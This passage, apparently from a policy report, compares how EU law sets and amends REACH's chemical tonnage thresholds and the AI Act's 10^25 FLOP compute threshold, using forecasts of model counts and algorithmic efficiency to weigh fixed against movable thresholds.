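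The annexes are easier to change. Under Article 131, the Commission drafts an amendment, and a committee of national officials set up under Article 133 votes on it. The European Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to block the draft, but only on limited grounds, such as that the Commission has exceeded its powers. Neither can rewrite it. This kind of committee procedure is called comitology.

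The Commission has often used this power. IFA's *Original text of the REACH regulation and its amendments* (2022), a list from a German workplace safety institute, includes changes to the rules on safety data sheets, safety assessments and exemptions. A list from the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance includes the 2015 regulation that introduced the extended one-generation study, which replaced an older test that followed two generations of animals. A firm at 1,000 tonnes must therefore submit different studies from those Parliament approved in 2006, although the threshold is the same.

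The Commission can come close to moving a threshold by moving a test requirement from one annex to another. If it moved the 28-day study from Annex VIII to Annex VII, a firm making 4 tonnes a year would have to submit a study that is now required only from 10 tonnes. It could not do the same with the chemical safety report, because Article 14 sets that report's 10-tonne threshold, and it could not create a new band at 50 tonnes. Requiring safety reports for the 294 known carcinogens and similar substances in the lowest band would therefore take new legislation.

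### What is left of the REACH revision

In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, but it then postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of Parliament that there would be no proposal.

The four tonnage thresholds therefore stay as they are, but the studies required in each band may change. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) notes that the Commission could still use the annexes to require more data in the low bands. Polymer registration, by contrast, no longer appears to be under consideration. A Commission spokesperson told C&I (*EU REACH regulation*) that work would continue on simplifying and modernising REACH "via other means".

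EU ministers have also approved a separate chemicals law that amends the rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*. It does not change REACH's tonnage bands.

An annex amendment can matter more than a new tonnage threshold. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* describes one example, the mixture assessment factor, which the Commission's environment department was still promoting in August 2026. The factor would make the safe level for each chemical stricter, because people come into contact with many chemicals at once while REACH mostly assesses them one at a time.

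In the earlier example of workers filling drums, better ventilation cut exposure to 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre. The no-effect level was 0.5, so the risk ratio was 0.8. A simple factor of 2 would halve the permitted level to 0.25 and raise the ratio to 1.6. The firm would need better controls, although neither its tonnage nor the substance's toxicity had changed. The version the department highlighted is more selective, and would divide an acceptable total risk among substances according to how much each contributes.

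Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *How does the EU’s chemicals regulation work?* call comitology undemocratic and opaque, while supporters say it can take the politics out of a technical question. Cefic had asked the Commission to change only the annexes, according to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*, a Romanian report based on one by Politico. But some of Cefic's opponents did not want to reopen the articles either. Julian Schenten of the environmental law group ClientEarth warned that a full revision carried a significant risk of dismantling REACH, and left-wing members of Parliament feared that the right would use a revision to weaken protection.

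### The Commission's power over 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as given on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for an amendment. The word "shall" suggests that the Commission has a duty to act, but it is left to judge when an amendment is necessary.

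A delegated act lets the Commission itself change limited parts of a law. Under Article 97, it must first consult experts from the member states. Once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They may object for any reason, whereas under REACH's annex procedure they need a specific ground. But they cannot set a different threshold. If the Commission picks 10^26 and Parliament would prefer 3 × 10^25, Parliament can only accept 10^26 or keep 10^25. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

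The Commission does not appear to have used this power by October 2026. EU lawmakers also left the threshold at 10^25 when they amended the AI Act that summer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend those for general-purpose models.

| Number or list | Where it is | Who can change it | Changed by October 2026? |
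|---|---|---|---|
| REACH's four tonnages | Article 12 | Parliament and the Council, if the Commission proposes it | No |
| Studies due in each band | Annexes VII to X | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council blocks it | Yes, several times |
| 10^25 FLOP | Article 51 of the AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No |
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines | The Commission alone | No |
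| 10^26 operations in California | State law | The state legislature | No |

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt it. New York and Illinois also put the threshold of 10^26 operations in their statutes. If the three legislatures later chose different thresholds, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

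The revoked Executive Order 14110 was the most flexible of these rules because it let the Commerce Secretary replace the 10^26 threshold without congressional approval.

### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

The most detailed proposal for changing the EU threshold is in an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and have the authorities review it twice a year. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

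The law firm Pinsent Masons observed in 2025 that a higher threshold would also suit the Commission's wish to reduce red tape. It quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that "large numbers of models" would exceed 10^25.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gave a compute figure for 25 of them, and only two were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, from the class of models presumed to pose systemic risk. Many of these figures are rough, because Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores when developers published too little. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could be on either side of 10^26.

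### More models above the threshold every year

The number of models above any fixed threshold rises as developers buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this growth in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% would go into training models for release. They divided that compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

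Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The ranges below contain 90% of the results.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median | 90% range | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 18–27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | 81 |

Epoch AI's count of 33 fits this forecast well, since the midpoint between the medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. Epoch AI also found 22 models that were probably, but not certainly, below 10^25, so the true number could have been as high as 55. The count doesn't cover 2026, because its newest models date from about mid-2025.

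Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual numbers all fell within their ranges. This is a fairly weak test, because they built the model with data from the same years. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. But both projections rely on Epoch AI's database, so they could share its errors. The database leaves out many less prominent models, which would make the totals too low.

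These are also not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate, because some developers will release their models only in China, and a model that only makes videos may not count as general-purpose.

The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If a full evaluation took one team two months, the AI Office would need eight teams to evaluate every new model in 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would delay the growth in the number of models above the threshold by roughly two years, since the forecast has 47 models above 10^26 by the end of 2027, about as many as it has above 10^25 at the end of 2025.

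A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier than a fixed one would. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release about 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change between 2025 and 2028. In their version, the regulator could reset the threshold every three months. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, any model above 5 × 10^25 would be covered for the next quarter. But the regulator would need to know the size of that run, which leading developers often keep secret.

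### The same capability for less compute

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, moving capable models below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is a nearly threefold reduction each year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The table applies threefold and sixfold annual reductions to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The sixfold rate is slightly above the top of the estimated range.

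| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years at the sixfold rate, a developer could reach this capability with less than half of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose at all.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, was at least as capable and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. This implies that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of just under three a year, though a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

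Whether the threshold should go up or down therefore depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If the EU wants to cover the leading models, whatever they can do, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to about 2 × 10^26 within two years to keep up with 4.5-fold annual growth. If the EU instead wants to cover every model with today's dangerous abilities, the threshold would have to fall over the same period to 1.1 × 10^24 at the threefold rate, about 1/180 of the first figure.

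Erben and colleagues prefer thresholds that follow the leading models, partly because regulators can evaluate only so many. They also argue that the same capability may become less dangerous as society adapts. For instance, if software companies use AI to find and fix most of the flaws that a model can exploit, criminals gain less from a copy of that model. But the defence may not come in time, and may not exist for every danger. Cheaper vaccines would help against a new virus only if someone could make and distribute them quickly enough.

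They would rely on the Commission to designate dangerous models below the threshold, a power that would matter more as the threshold rose.

### Whether a tonne ages

A tonne of formaldehyde is as toxic today as it was in 2006, so tonnage has no close equivalent to algorithmic progress. But the exposure from each tonne can change greatly. If a firm uses 50 tonnes of a solvent a year in sealed equipment that loses 0.1%, 50 kilograms escape. If customers later use the same 50 tonnes in household sprays, nearly all of it reaches the air. Exposure could rise almost a thousandfold without moving the firm into a higher band. Stricter emission controls could reduce exposure just as sharply.

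The firm has to update its dossier for the new use, and its safety report should then cover the extra exposure. The required hazard data may stay the same.

Chemists can also make products more potent. A few grams per hectare of a modern sulfonylurea herbicide can do the work of a kilogram or more of an older product. A firm could similarly replace 50 tonnes of an old industrial additive with 500 kilograms of a stronger one, which it would not have to register. If the new additive was a hundred times as toxic, the people exposed to it would be no safer.

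These changes do not all support moving the tonnages in the same direction, so the EU could not adjust them by a set yearly rate. It makes more sense to change which studies the annexes require, or to deal with particular substances through evaluation and restriction. By contrast, regulators can expect a compute threshold to go out of date, even if they don't know exactly how quickly.

### Fixed and movable thresholds

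A fixed threshold is easier to plan for. A chemical firm deciding whether to build a 90-tonne or a 150-tonne plant can work out which studies it will need, and expect the threshold to last for the life of the plant. AI developers plan over shorter periods, but a change during a training run could still disrupt their plans. If a developer started a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission then lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24, the developer would need an evaluation programme and better security partway through the run. The Commission could apply the new threshold only to later runs, though some developers might then start runs early to avoid it.

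Putting the threshold in the articles also makes it harder for any one group to change. The failed revision of REACH is an example, since both industry and environmental groups had reasons to fear what Parliament might do. But useful changes can stall too, such as the fuller data on low-volume chemicals that the Commission promised in 2020. Fixed tonnages did not prevent lobbying either, because lobbyists could focus on the annexes and on whether REACH would be revised at all. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 93 meetings between commissioners or their staff and industry, and 14 with civil society.

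Lobbying over the compute threshold will probably favour increases. A rise from 10^25 to 10^26 would free particular companies from costly duties, so those companies would have a strong reason to argue for it. A lower threshold would benefit the public, but each person would gain little, and most would never hear about the decision. Parliament or the Council could block an increase, but neither could force the Commission to lower the number.

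The procedure for changing REACH's tonnages would be too slow for a compute threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a thirtieth in the time it took to adopt REACH. It would fall by about 42% in six months, the longest objection period for a delegated act. The AI Act's delegated-act procedure is therefore fast enough for a threshold that is already approximate, provided that the Commission decides to use the procedure.
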